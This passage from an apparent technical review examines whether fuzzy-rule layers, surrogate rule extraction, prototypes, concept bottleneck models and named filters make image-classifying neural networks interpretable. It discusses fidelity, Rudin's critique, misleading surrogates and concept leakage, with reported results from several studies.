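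The one clear disadvantage of rules was that people predicted the network's answers significantly less well from memory than when they could read the rules. With weights, there was no significant drop. If rules about six attributes are already hard to remember, a person could hardly keep a rule with hundreds of conditions in mind while looking at a series of images.

Fuzzy rules may be harder to use than the ones in this study. In an earlier round with 24 students, Rawshan and colleagues found that people used the tree by checking one limit after another until they reached an answer. This works because only one path applies to each case. With fuzzy rules, several apply at once, and a reader has to multiply memberships and compare the results. We therefore can't tell from the study how well people would do with a fuzzy layer, but it gives no reason to expect them to find rules easier than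 weights.

*EUCA* (2021) reports what people said about different kinds of explanation, including for a system that recognises birds in images. Some liked that a rule could point out something they might miss in the picture. Others wanted to see the bird as well, because text alone was not enough. Longer rules quickly lost their simplicity, while short ones could be too vague. One participant complained that a rule "could apply to so many other birds". *EUCA* suggests showing the full rule and highlighting the parts that describe the present case. That could work when the rule describes visible features, such as a red crest and a short beak, but in a fuzzy layer the highlighted parts would be conditions on numbered features.

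Yeganejou and colleagues have not yet tested DCNFIS with readers. They write that comparing its explanations with others will require user studies, which they plan to run after improving the explanations. People can tell a boot from a sneaker without any explanation, so they will often guess the network's answer correctly. A study would be more informative if it asked them to predict the answers for images that the network gets wrong. One group could see the rules with their medoids and saliency maps, another similar pictures from an ordinary network, and a third no explanation. If the first group did no better than the second, the rules would have added nothing to the pictures.

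## Do rules fitted after training explain a network better?

One can also fit a separate set of rules to a network's behaviour, instead of building rules into the network. People then read these rules, called a surrogate model, to learn about the network. The network keeps its accuracy because it still makes the decisions, and the approach works on networks that nobody can retrain. The rules can be short, and they can refer to the network's original inputs instead of the unnamed features before its last layer.

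But the surrogate does not make the decisions, so researchers have to show that it resembles the network. They usually do this by reporting its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree. Most fuzzy surrogates have been tested on tables of named measurements. Only one of the four systems described below has been tried on images, and it uses rules with sharp limits.

### Rules from the features a network relies on

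Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*, use the trained network to decide which features each rule should mention. Their explainer works like this:

1. **Importance.** For each training example, an attribution method gives every input feature a number for how much it contributed to the network's answer. One such method, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activity on the example with its activity on a reference input.
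2. **Fuzzy sets.** The explainer divides the range of each feature into evenly spaced triangular sets, such as "low", "medium" and "high". All the rules share these sets.
3. **Candidate rules.** For each example, it writes one rule about the most important feature, one about the top two and one about the top three. Each feature gets the label that fits it best, and the THEN part is the example's class.
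4. **Weights.** It adds up how well the examples of the rule's class meet the conditions, and does the same for all other examples. If the totals are 6 and 2, the rule has a confidence of 6/8 = 0.75 and a weight of (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. When two rules have the same conditions but different classes, the one with the higher weight stays. Rules with a weight of zero or less go.
5. **Pruning.** It removes a rule if a shorter one reaches the same class with some of the same conditions and at least the same confidence. For example, "feature 1 is low and feature 5 is high", with a confidence of 0.899, replaces a version that adds "and feature 9 is low" and has a confidence of only 0.765.
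6. **Selection.** It keeps a fixed share of the most confident rules for each class.

A new case gets the class of the rule with the highest product of firing strength and weight. These rules avoid several faults of the rules in DCNFIS. Each has at most three conditions, and "low" means the same in all of them.

One test used 1,000 artificial examples with ten features between 0 and 1. The class depended only on whether exactly one of the first two features rounded to 1. This pattern, known as XOR, is hard for many rule learners because neither feature is informative on its own. For one trained network, the explainer produced five rules, three of which described the pattern using the two relevant features. On average, the rules classified 96.5% of the test cases correctly and agreed with the network on 93%.

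The rules were therefore right more often than they agreed with the network. They disagreed with it on 7% of the cases but were wrong on only 3.5%. With two classes, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so in at least half of the disagreements the rules were right and the network was wrong. The rules can't explain those mistakes because they don't reproduce them.

The likely reason is in step 3. As Aghaeipoor and colleagues write the algorithm, each rule takes its class from the example's label rather than from the network's prediction. The network influences only the choice of features. The rules are therefore closer to a new classifier trained with the network's help than to a description of the network, and the researchers point out that the rules could be used as a standalone model.

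Aghaeipoor and colleagues also tested the explainer on medical data. For one breast-cancer dataset with 1,000 measurements of gene activity, it needed about 30 rules with two conditions each, and these used only about ten of the measurements. On another dataset, two versions of the explainer reached the highest fidelity with about two rules. The researchers call that fidelity unreliable because one class was far more common than the others and two rules were too few to cover all the classes.

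Across six datasets, the explainer's rules did not differ significantly in fidelity from those of ECLAIRE, a method that extracts rules with sharp limits. With so few datasets, the test could have missed a difference. Most versions of the explainer produced significantly fewer rules than ECLAIRE.

The dataset closest to images contained 20,000 capital letters, each represented by 16 statistics computed beforehand from its picture. Aghaeipoor and colleagues leave images and convolutional networks to future work. Rules about pixels would probably be of little use, since "pixel 312 is bright" means something different whenever the object moves. If the method were applied to the output of a convolutional base, its rules would be much shorter than those of DCNFIS but would refer to the same unnamed features.

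### Two systems from 2026

*Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers* (Tekin, 2026) learns the rules from the model's own predictions, so they are a surrogate in the full sense. The fuzzy sets also depend on the predictions, because a small decision tree for each feature finds the values at which the model's prediction tends to change. If ages run from 20 to 80 and the prediction tends to change at 30 and 50, the sets for "low", "medium" and "high" are centred midway between neighbouring values, at 25, 40 and 65. The method then picks four to seven features, forms every combination of their labels, and gives each combination the class that the model mostly predicts there. Finally, it discards weak rules and drops conditions that make little difference.

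These changes raised mean fidelity from 0.736, for a basic method from 1992, to 0.893. The comparison covers five datasets and one type of model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Excluding one dataset where the 1992 method did unusually badly reduces the gain from 15.7 percentage points to 10.4. The largest single improvement, 11.3 points, came from computing AND by multiplying memberships instead of taking the smallest one. Fitting the sets to the model's predictions added only about two points.

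Tekin's wider test used 12 classification datasets and four types of model, including small neural networks. The fuzzy rules had a mean fidelity of 0.889 and an ordinary decision tree fitted to the same predictions had 0.900, but the difference was not significant. The tree needed about 17 branches on average and the fuzzy system about 176 rules. Each fuzzy rule was short, averaging 3.6 conditions in words such as "high", but no readers compared the rules with the tree. For predictions of house prices, where fidelity is the share of variation in the model's output that the rules or tree reproduce, the fuzzy rules scored 0.422 and the tree 0.840. Tekin did not test images.

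Tekin also reports that the method is weak on patterns like XOR, probably because it ranks features one at a time, so a feature that matters only in combination with others looks useless. Aghaeipoor and colleagues instead get their ranking from a network that has already learned the combination.

The other system, from *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis, 2026), is closely related to the ship-engine model described earlier and also ends in a fuzzy layer. It gives engineers a gradient-based ranking of the sensor readings and rules from a fuzzy decision tree fitted to similar cases. The network separates healthy from worn engine parts with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

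The two explanations do not always agree. For one worn compressor, the ranking puts air pressure first, with a score of 0.72, and exhaust pressure second, with 0.55. The rules mention exhaust pressure and the temperature of the air leaving the compressor, but not air pressure. Engine readings tend to rise and fall together, so a tree can predict the network's answer from one reading even when the network relies on another.

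Kalogeropoulos and colleagues checked their explanations on artificial data in which three known features determined the class. The features in the tree had more than 90% agreement with the true ones. But the artificial features were probably independent of each other, so none could serve as a proxy for another. The researchers don't report how often the trees agree with the network.

The same artificial data provide some evidence for building fuzzy rules into the network. Agreement between the features that plain gradients ranked highest and the true ones was 0.96 with a fuzzy layer and 0.88 without one. The test used tabular data, so the result may not carry over to saliency maps of images.

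### Rules about patches of an image

Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (2025), did test their rules on images. The rules are crisp, meaning that each condition is either true or false. For handwritten digits, the procedure is:

1. Cut each image into overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels, which gives 484 patches.
2. Train a small network to guess the digit from a single patch and its position. It is right about half the time.
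3. Train a larger network that receives the whole image and the small network's probabilities for every patch, 5,624 numbers in all. Its first layer rounds each number to one of 100 steps.
4. For each training image, build a rule one condition at a time, always adding the condition that most improves agreement with the larger network.
5. Keep the rules that cover the most images until every training image has at least one.

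The rounding in step 3 makes the search easier. The network's answer can change only when an input crosses from one rounded value to the next, so the rules need thresholds only at those crossings.

One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like parts of a 9, and a lower patch not to look like part of an 8. An 8 could satisfy the first three conditions, but the last one rules it out. This rule is much easier for a person to follow than a condition on feature 1.

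The results were very good for digits and much weaker for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The third dataset, FER2013, contains faces, which a network with a slightly different design sorted into happy and not happy. All figures except the number of rules are percentages of the test images.

| Images | Network accuracy | Fidelity | No rule applies | Fidelity where a rule applies | Rules |
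|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.61 | 99.05 | 2.13 | 99.0 | 1,825 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.65 | 76.55 | 24.42 | 69.0 | 22,233 |
| FER2013 | 92.46 | 91.49 | 16.01 | 89.9 | 7,277 |

Boutay and colleagues count an image that no rule covers as an agreement, which raises the fidelity scores. The fifth column leaves out those images and is calculated from the two columns before it. On CIFAR-10, the rules agree with the network on only 69% of the images they cover. There is nearly one rule for every two training images, and the average rule covers six, so many of the rules come close to memorising individual photographs.

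The method also trains a new network designed for rule extraction instead of explaining an existing one, though the new network is about as accurate as an ordinary VGG network. Whether a patch "looks like part of a 9" depends on the small network, whose workings remain unexplained.

### Why agreement is not enough

A surrogate can have high fidelity without describing the network's behaviour where it matters. Suppose a network screens 1,000 X-rays and flags 50 as showing a tumour. The rule "no X-ray shows a tumour" matches the network's output on 95% of the images but on none of the 50 flagged images, which are the ones a doctor would ask about. The two-rule surrogate for the breast-cancer data may have had high fidelity for the same reason.

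Even when a surrogate agrees with the network, it may do so for a different reason, like the temperature rule for a fan that responds only to humidity. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of language models, found that two models can give the same predictions while relying on different parts of the input.

A model that closely matches a network's output can also miss what makes the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear models to networks that predict numbers. Some of these surrogates matched the network's output closely but were less accurate than the network, and in some cases than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small difference between network and surrogate contained much of what the network had learned beyond a simple trend.

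Neural networks may be especially hard to imitate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical prediction models and wrote a simpler stand-in for each. The stand-ins were least faithful for the neural networks, although the researchers had expected models made of decision trees to be harder to imitate. Access to the weights of two of the networks raised the average R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

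### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that people making decisions about matters like bail or medical treatment should use models that are interpretable from the start rather than rely on explanations fitted after training. She argues that an explanation matching everything the original model computes would be equal to that model and make it unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate model agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user who can't tell which one has no reason to trust any of them.

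Taken literally, this claim is a little too strong. The exact translations by Mantas and colleagues show that perfect fidelity is possible, though it need not make a network easier to understand. A user with access to the network can also run both models on the case at hand and see whether they agree. This comparison would reveal the one case in ten, but not a surrogate that gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

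Rudin considers that second problem more important. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to approximate the scores of a program that doesn't take race as an input. The COMPAS formula is secret, so Rudin doesn't claim to know how it works, but she thinks it may well not depend on race beyond those correlations.

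She also disputes that black boxes are necessary for accuracy. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suspects that simple models can often match complex ones, because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well and some of them are likely to be simple. The argument is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. She accepts that deep networks have large advantages on images, where a short list of rules about pixels would make no sense.

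### Does a fuzzy last layer meet Rudin's standard?

Rudin gives no single definition of interpretability, but she says an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. Her example for images is a network that ends in a prototype layer. During training, this layer picks out parts of training images, such as the head of a blue jay, as prototypes. To classify a new bird, the network measures how similar the bird's parts are to the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin counts these comparisons as real explanations because the network uses them to reach its answer.

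The prototype layer also sits on top of a convolutional base that nobody can interpret, so by this standard such a base does not disqualify a network with a fuzzy last layer. The two designs are also similar, since a membership function measures how close a feature is to a centre, much as the prototype layer measures similarity to a stored patch.

DCNFIS still seems to fall short of what Rudin wants. Its final step has the built-in interpretability she calls for, but what people see is mostly the kind of explanation she warns against. A prototype is part of a real image, so a person can look at it, whereas the centre of a fuzzy rule is a list of numbers that may match no image. Training could also have put that centre elsewhere without changing any answer. The medoids and saliency maps that stand in for it are post-hoc, and Rudin criticises saliency maps in particular because they show which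 part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. She also notes that people can handle only about seven items at once, and a DCNFIS rule can have hundreds of conditions.

### Rules that hide a bias

In Rudin's COMPAS example, the surrogate mentions race even though the model might not use it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate can also omit a feature the model does use, even when its fidelity is perfect. Their proof takes two features that are always equal. If the model uses one and the surrogate uses the other, they agree on every case in the data.

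They then tested whether such rules mislead people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. All rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not jail time or missed court dates. They fitted three sets of rules to it and showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one of the three sets. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

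| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only jail and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. All three sets of rules had nearly the same fidelity, so fidelity could not have predicted these differences. The students had also read beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

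Lakkaraju and Bastani chose their rules to mislead, whereas the fuzzy explainers above are not designed to do so. But any method that keeps rules short has to leave features out, and it could drop race by accident if postcode and income predict the model's answers as well as race does.

Built-in rules can also hide what a network relies on. If a network judged photographs of people, the condition "feature 17 is high" might depend largely on skin colour. A reader would see nothing wrong with the rule, even though it would be an exact part of the calculation.

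### What approximate explanations can still do

Defenders of post-hoc explanations accept that these are approximate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to scientific models, which also leave out or distort details but can still help people understand. It adds that users must know where an explanation departs from the truth. Counting the cases where a surrogate's answers differ from the network's meets this condition only partly, because finding out whether it reaches them differently takes further experiments.

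*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that post-hoc explanations can give people some grasp of a model as a whole, but cannot explain why the model produces its outputs.

The more practical defence of approximate explanations is that they can help people find faults. Rudin herself describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's illness. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. Tekin similarly values fuzzy rules because they can show in one line that a model relies on race.

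Questioning a model may work better than reading one fixed set of rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore their biased model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

Surrogate rules seem less useful for spotting individual errors. Tekin measured how strongly the rules that fire for a case disagree about its class, and used this to predict where the model would be wrong. The average AUC was 0.586, only a little better than chance, compared with 0.766 for the model's own probabilities.

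A suspected fault is also easier to check than a result that shows no fault. If a surrogate's rules include race, a reader can change the recorded race in a few hundred cases and see whether the network's answers change. This would settle the question that ProPublica's linear model left open. If the rules don't include race, the network may still use it, but a reader who trusts the rules has no reason to run the test.

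## Can the features in the rules be given meanings?

Xi acknowledged that the features in a fuzzy layer have no fixed meaning. We therefore can't test the condition "feature 17 is high" the way we can test a rule about race, because we don't know what to change in the photograph. Researchers have tried to give the features meaning with pictures of typical examples, concepts that people have labelled, and names for the filters of a trained network.

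### Conditions that refer to pictures

Like the bird network that Rudin describes, a fuzzy rule can compare a new image with prototypes: "IF the image looks like this training image THEN the class is ankle boot". Angelov and Soares introduced xDNN, a fuzzy system that uses such rules, in 2020. According to *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Interpretable Image Classification* (Sovatzidi, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2024), xDNN runs the training images through an existing network and selects as prototypes the images at the peaks of density, where many others have similar features. DCNFIS also displays typical images but, unlike xDNN, does not use them in its rules.

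An xDNN condition concerns the whole image, so a reader can't tell whether a match comes from the shoe or the background. Sovatzidi and colleagues' system compares regions instead. It divides each image into groups of similar neighbouring pixels and averages VGG-16 features over each group. It keeps the regions that are close together both in the image and in their features, since these probably show the object. It then clusters the regions of each class and uses the medoids as prototypes.

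The system gives each prototype match a membership value and a separate non-membership value. In an intuitionistic fuzzy set, these can add up to less than 1, and the remainder, called hesitancy, is meant to represent doubt. For example, a membership of 0.6 and a non-membership of 0.3 leave a hesitancy of 0.1. The prototypes and classes form a graph in which each node repeatedly raises or lowers its neighbours' values until the values settle.

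This system correctly classified 92.0% of the test images in Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 102 classes, compared with 90.3% for VGG-16 and 94.3% for xDNN. The researchers illustrate its explanations with a photograph of a flamingo. The image was very similar to the prototypes "Flamingo-head" and "Flamingo-body", but also to "Rhino-body", because dark blue areas of the background resembled a rhino's body. Clustering does not produce names, so a person presumably looked at the medoid and called it "Rhino-body", though "Dark bluish surface" might have been more accurate.

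The very high hesitancy for "Rhino-body", which the explanation includes as if it were a further reason to reject the class, adds no information beyond the membership. The non-membership of every node had fallen to zero by the end of the calculation, so the hesitancy depended only on the membership.

### Rules about patches of tissue

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis later made the pictures part of short rules, in the system for images of the digestive tract described in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (October 2026). Its base is a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, and the researchers leave its weights unchanged. The system works like this:

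1. The transformer divides an image into 196 patches and computes 384 features for each.
2. Clustering the training patches of each class gives the prototypes.
3. For each new patch, the system divides the distance to a prototype by the sum of the distances to all prototypes and subtracts the result from 1. It rescales this similarity to run from 0 to 1.
4. Fuzzy sets turn the similarity into a word, such as "low", "medium" or "high".
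5. For each prototype of a class, the system multiplies the similarity by the membership in the best-fitting word. The average is the evidence for that class.
6. The patch gets the class with more evidence, and an image counts as abnormal if at least half of its patches do.

The system builds rules by recording which words counted for or against each class in the training patches, keeping the most important ones and removing duplicates. One rule classifies a patch as abnormal if its similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is high and its similarity to normal prototype 1 is low. A doctor can look at a real patch for each prototype. For images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera, the system produced 35 rules with at most six conditions each. Unlike a surrogate, which may disagree with the classifier, the rules reproduced its decisions exactly when scored.

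The next table compares the fuzzy rules with a linear classifier, essentially an ordinary last layer, on the same features. GastroNet is a large collection of endoscopy images. The scores for the first two tasks are AUCs. The score for outlining polyps measures overlap with the true outline, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Base trained on | Fuzzy rules | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule images, normal or abnormal | GastroNet | 0.80 | 0.83 |
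| | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Other endoscopy images, normal or abnormal | GastroNet | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Outlining polyps | GastroNet | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| | ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The rules lose little performance when the base is trained on similar images. More prototypes also help. On the capsule images, going from 5 to 15 prototypes per class raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85 without lengthening the rules, but a reader then has to learn 30 pictures instead of 10.

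The words and pictures can still mislead. The similarities are relative, like the memberships in fuzzy c-means, so "high similarity" can describe tissue unlike anything in the training images. The abnormal prototypes may also show healthy tissue, because training for the classification tasks treats every patch of an abnormal image as abnormal. The researchers acknowledge that this may bias the prototypes.

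The evidence formula can also reduce the evidence that a patch is abnormal when the patch becomes more similar to abnormal tissue. Suppose "medium" peaks at a similarity of 0.5 and "high" at 0.8, and each curve falls in a straight line to zero at the other's peak. A similarity of 0.5 to an abnormal prototype is fully "medium" and contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the evidence. A similarity of 0.6 is "medium" to degree 0.67 and contributes only 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4. The researchers deliberately give less weight to similarities that fall between two words, but a doctor would hardly expect this effect from reading the rules.

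Besides classifying images, the rules can be used to compare artificial images with real ones. When the researchers applied them to artificial images of polyps from a program called StyleGAN, an average of 85 of the 196 patches counted as abnormal, compared with 124 for real polyps. One abnormal prototype was the closest match for 10% of the patches in real polyps but for none in the artificial ones. A developer could look at that prototype to see what kind of tissue the program fails to generate.

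### Does "similar" mean that two images look alike?

Hoffmann and colleagues objected to prototype explanations in 2021 because two images can be close in feature space without looking alike to a person. The network might match two patches because of a fine texture that nobody would notice. Even when the likeness is visible, a picture does not show which aspect of it the network used. Someone shown a rhino's body as a prototype will probably think of its shape, although the flamingo's background matched it in colour.

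People can at least notice a strange match. Sovatzidi and colleagues found the reason for the rhino match by looking at the regions involved, which would have been impossible with a condition on feature 1. Experiments are needed to show whether such matches usually make sense to people. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis plan to evaluate their rules with clinicians. A useful test would be to show doctors a new patch and several prototypes and see whether they choose the same match as the system.

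### Concepts that people teach the network

Researchers can choose the concepts in advance instead of guessing what a picture means. In a concept bottleneck model, people label the training images with concepts such as "yellow" or "has laces". The first part of the model predicts a score for each concept, and the second part predicts the class from these scores. If the model misses the laces on a shoe, a user can set the score for "has laces" to 1 and get a new prediction. Researchers call this an intervention.

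A fuzzy layer could use these scores as its inputs, so that its rules would refer to laces instead of feature 1. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) built something similar without bell curves in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*. Their Deep Concept Reasoner represents each concept by a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and by an embedding, a longer list of numbers that can hold more detail. For each image and class, two small networks use the embeddings to build a rule. One determines whether each concept is relevant, and the other determines whether it appears as it is or with "not" in front of it. The model then applies the rule to the degrees of truth.

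Barbiero and colleagues give the example of recognising a banana by the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". A suitable rule is "IF the fruit is yellow and not round THEN it is a banana", which leaves out "soft" because bananas can be soft or hard. Suppose a fruit is yellow to degree 0.9 and round to degree 0.2. "Not round" then has degree 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The model computes AND by taking the smallest degree, so the fruit is a banana to degree 0.8.

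The model found the correct rules on several artificial problems. In one test it was trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums. It got 97.4% of the sums right, while four systems that were given the rules of addition got between 97.2% and 98.0%. One of its rules was that the sum is 17 if one digit is 9 and the other is 8.

But the model produces a new rule for every image. To describe a whole class, the researchers join the rules for its training images with OR, and they acknowledge that the combined rule may not match the model's exact reasoning.

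The embeddings cause a more serious problem. Suppose the model classifies an image of a lemon, which it scores as yellow and not round, just like a banana. The degrees of truth can't separate the two fruits, but the embeddings may contain enough detail to recognise the lemon. The small networks could then produce a different banana rule for this image that requires the fruit to be round. The lemon doesn't satisfy that rule, so the model correctly rejects "banana", but the reason it gives is that the fruit is not round, which is also true of bananas.

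Barbiero and colleagues trained models on one set of facial attributes and tested them on a partly different set. Interpretable models that used only the degrees of truth performed near chance, while the Deep Concept Reasoner still did well. The researchers attribute this to the additional information in the embeddings. That information helps accuracy, but it means the conditions in the rules did not contain everything that decided the answer. According to *CLMN* (2025), which uses similar rules to classify text, the rules alone would perform badly because they don't make full use of the underlying features.

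### Leakage

Researchers call it leakage when a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept itself. This can happen even without embeddings. Suppose a network gives every banana a score of 0.95 for "yellow" and every lemon 0.85. Both fruits count as yellow, so the concept scores look perfectly accurate, but the second part of the model can use the difference between the scores to distinguish the fruits. A fuzzy rule with a narrow bell curve around 0.95 could also distinguish them, while appearing to be a rule about colour.

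*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for the concept "young". This leakage does not lower the model's accuracy, so it can be hard to notice. The paper measures leakage by training two simple classifiers to predict the class, one from the true concepts and one from the predicted scores. If the classifier using the predicted scores is more accurate, those scores must contain information beyond the concepts.

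*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) illustrates the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. Training can therefore make the aggressiveness score also carry information about spread. A doctor who corrects the score would unknowingly change that information too, and might get a worse recommendation.

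Parisini and colleagues show leakage on a small artificial problem with two concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for the first concept followed the answer more closely than they followed the concept. The main causes of leakage they found were an incomplete list of concepts, too little weight on the concept labels, representations that can hold too much information, and a final classifier of the wrong form. They also found leakage in concept embedding models, which supplied the Deep Concept Reasoner's embeddings in the experiments with labelled concepts.

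A low leakage score does not prove that the concepts explain the answer either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the concept predictions of four designs revealed about the class than the true concepts did. The excess was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic design. It was only 0.002 for the fourth, ECBM, but that is because ECBM predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, which have little to do with the decision.

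The strictest remedy is to train the two parts separately and round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Separate training removes the pressure on the first part to encode the class, and rounding removes the decimals that could carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition. But rounding also removes the degrees that make the rules fuzzy.

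*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers have gone too far in trying to eliminate leakage. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", for instance, a model that may use only the labelled concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. In a test on bird species, removing concepts reduced accuracy more in models that limited leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-created the Deep Concept Reasoner, proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict well when a user has set all the concepts to their true values. A user's corrections should then still improve the answer.

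This defence of leakage is reasonable for people who want accurate models they can correct, but weaker for people who want to read a rule and know why the model gave an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either when the list of concepts is incomplete. That seems too strong for a model that rounds its concept values and uses nothing else to reach an answer, because its predictions follow entirely from the concepts, even if they are often wrong.

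### Names for the filters of a finished network

Labelling concepts for thousands of images is expensive. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, instead look for names that fit what a convolutional network has already learned. Their method produces crisp rules as follows:

1. Train the network as usual, then measure how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to each training image.
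2. Count a filter as "on" if its response exceeds a threshold based on its average and spread.
3. Give the resulting table of ones and zeros to a program that learns rules with exceptions. These rules replace the rest of the network.
4. For each filter in the rules, find the ten images with the strongest response, and compare the region the filter responds to with outlines in which people have marked every object.
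5. Name the filter after the object that covers most of the region, and add any others that come close.

A rule such as "IF filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off THEN class 2" might then become "IF there is a bathtub and no bed THEN the room is a bathroom". A person can see at once whether the second rule makes sense.

The rules reduce accuracy much more than those of DCNFIS. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, for traffic signs and for scenes such as rooms. The fourth column gives results after extra training that makes each class rely on a few strongly responding filters. The last column gives the total number of conditions in the rules after this training.

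| Images | Network | Rules | Rules after extra training | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97 | 92 | 92 | 12 |
| The same and kitchen | 94 | 84 | 86 | 16 |
| Five kinds of room | 85 | 64 | 67 | 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70 | 42 | 44 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 75 | 85 | 99 |

Padalkar and colleagues attribute the loss to turning the filters' responses into ones and zeros, which discards more information as the number of classes grows. Still, the rule base for 43 traffic signs has only 99 conditions in total, while each rule of DCNFIS has hundreds.

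The names are less certain than they look. A filter may respond to several things, so the method can give it several names. A filter that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers might be named "cabinets1 door1". To check the names, the researchers looked at the regions the filters responded to in correctly classified test images, and counted a success if at least one of the named objects was visible. Filters with more names did better on this test, but a name that lists more objects is more likely to pass and tells the reader less.

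Some filters have no clear name. For their earlier system *ERIC* (2020), Townsend and colleagues named filters by hand after looking at the ten images that activated each one most strongly. Many filters picked out a recognisable kind of image within a class. Others responded mostly to forests, and the researchers had trouble saying how these filters differed. Naming is easier when the possible meanings are few and distinct. A small example in *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) only required matching three output units to X, O and an empty square.

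### Do single neurons have single meanings?

Many researchers expect naming to fail in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) summarises the usual view that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons (the individual units of a layer). On this view, the network spreads each concept over many neurons, and one neuron responds to a mixture of apparently unrelated things. If that is true of the filters in a rule, "bathtub" may be only the most common of several meanings.

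Two publications dispute this view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most individual neurons are understandable. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic reports in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

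These findings make it more plausible that researchers can name the features in a rule, but Cammarata's estimate concerns a language model, and the filters of an image network may differ. Anthropic's finding is also consistent with a neuron representing different things in different cases. If filters do this, "filter 54 is on" could mean a bathtub in one photograph and a white sofa in another. A fixed name would then be wrong for some images, although a reader who sees the region the filter responds to might notice the error.

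### How much of the gain comes from fuzzy logic?

The rules in this section are easier to understand than those of DCNFIS mainly because they are about recognizable things, such as bathtubs, bananas and patches of tissue. NeSyFOLD produces such rules without fuzzy logic. Barbiero and colleagues list rules from the Deep Concept Reasoner for three artificial problems. Replacing the degrees of truth in those rules with plain true and false changed at most 0.02% of the answers.

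A study of sewer pipes allows a more direct comparison. In *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks*, Le, Ma and Straccia (2026) trained a vision transformer to recognise 14 standard inspection codes, such as those for cracks, roots and displaced joints. A decision tree fitted to the true codes supplied 19 rules that rate a pipe's condition from 1 to 5. For a new image, the system multiplies the degrees to which a rule's conditions hold, weights the result by how reliable the rule was on the training data, and combines the rules for each rating. Leakage should be limited because the network was trained only on the codes and not on the ratings.

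Le and colleagues measured performance by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. A similar network that predicted the rating directly from the image scored 0.435, and the system with codes and rules scored 0.535. When they gave the rules the true codes instead of the predicted ones, the score rose to 0.726. On the images set aside for choosing between fuzzy degrees and codes rounded to on or off, the degrees scored 0.531 and the best rounded version scored 0.528.

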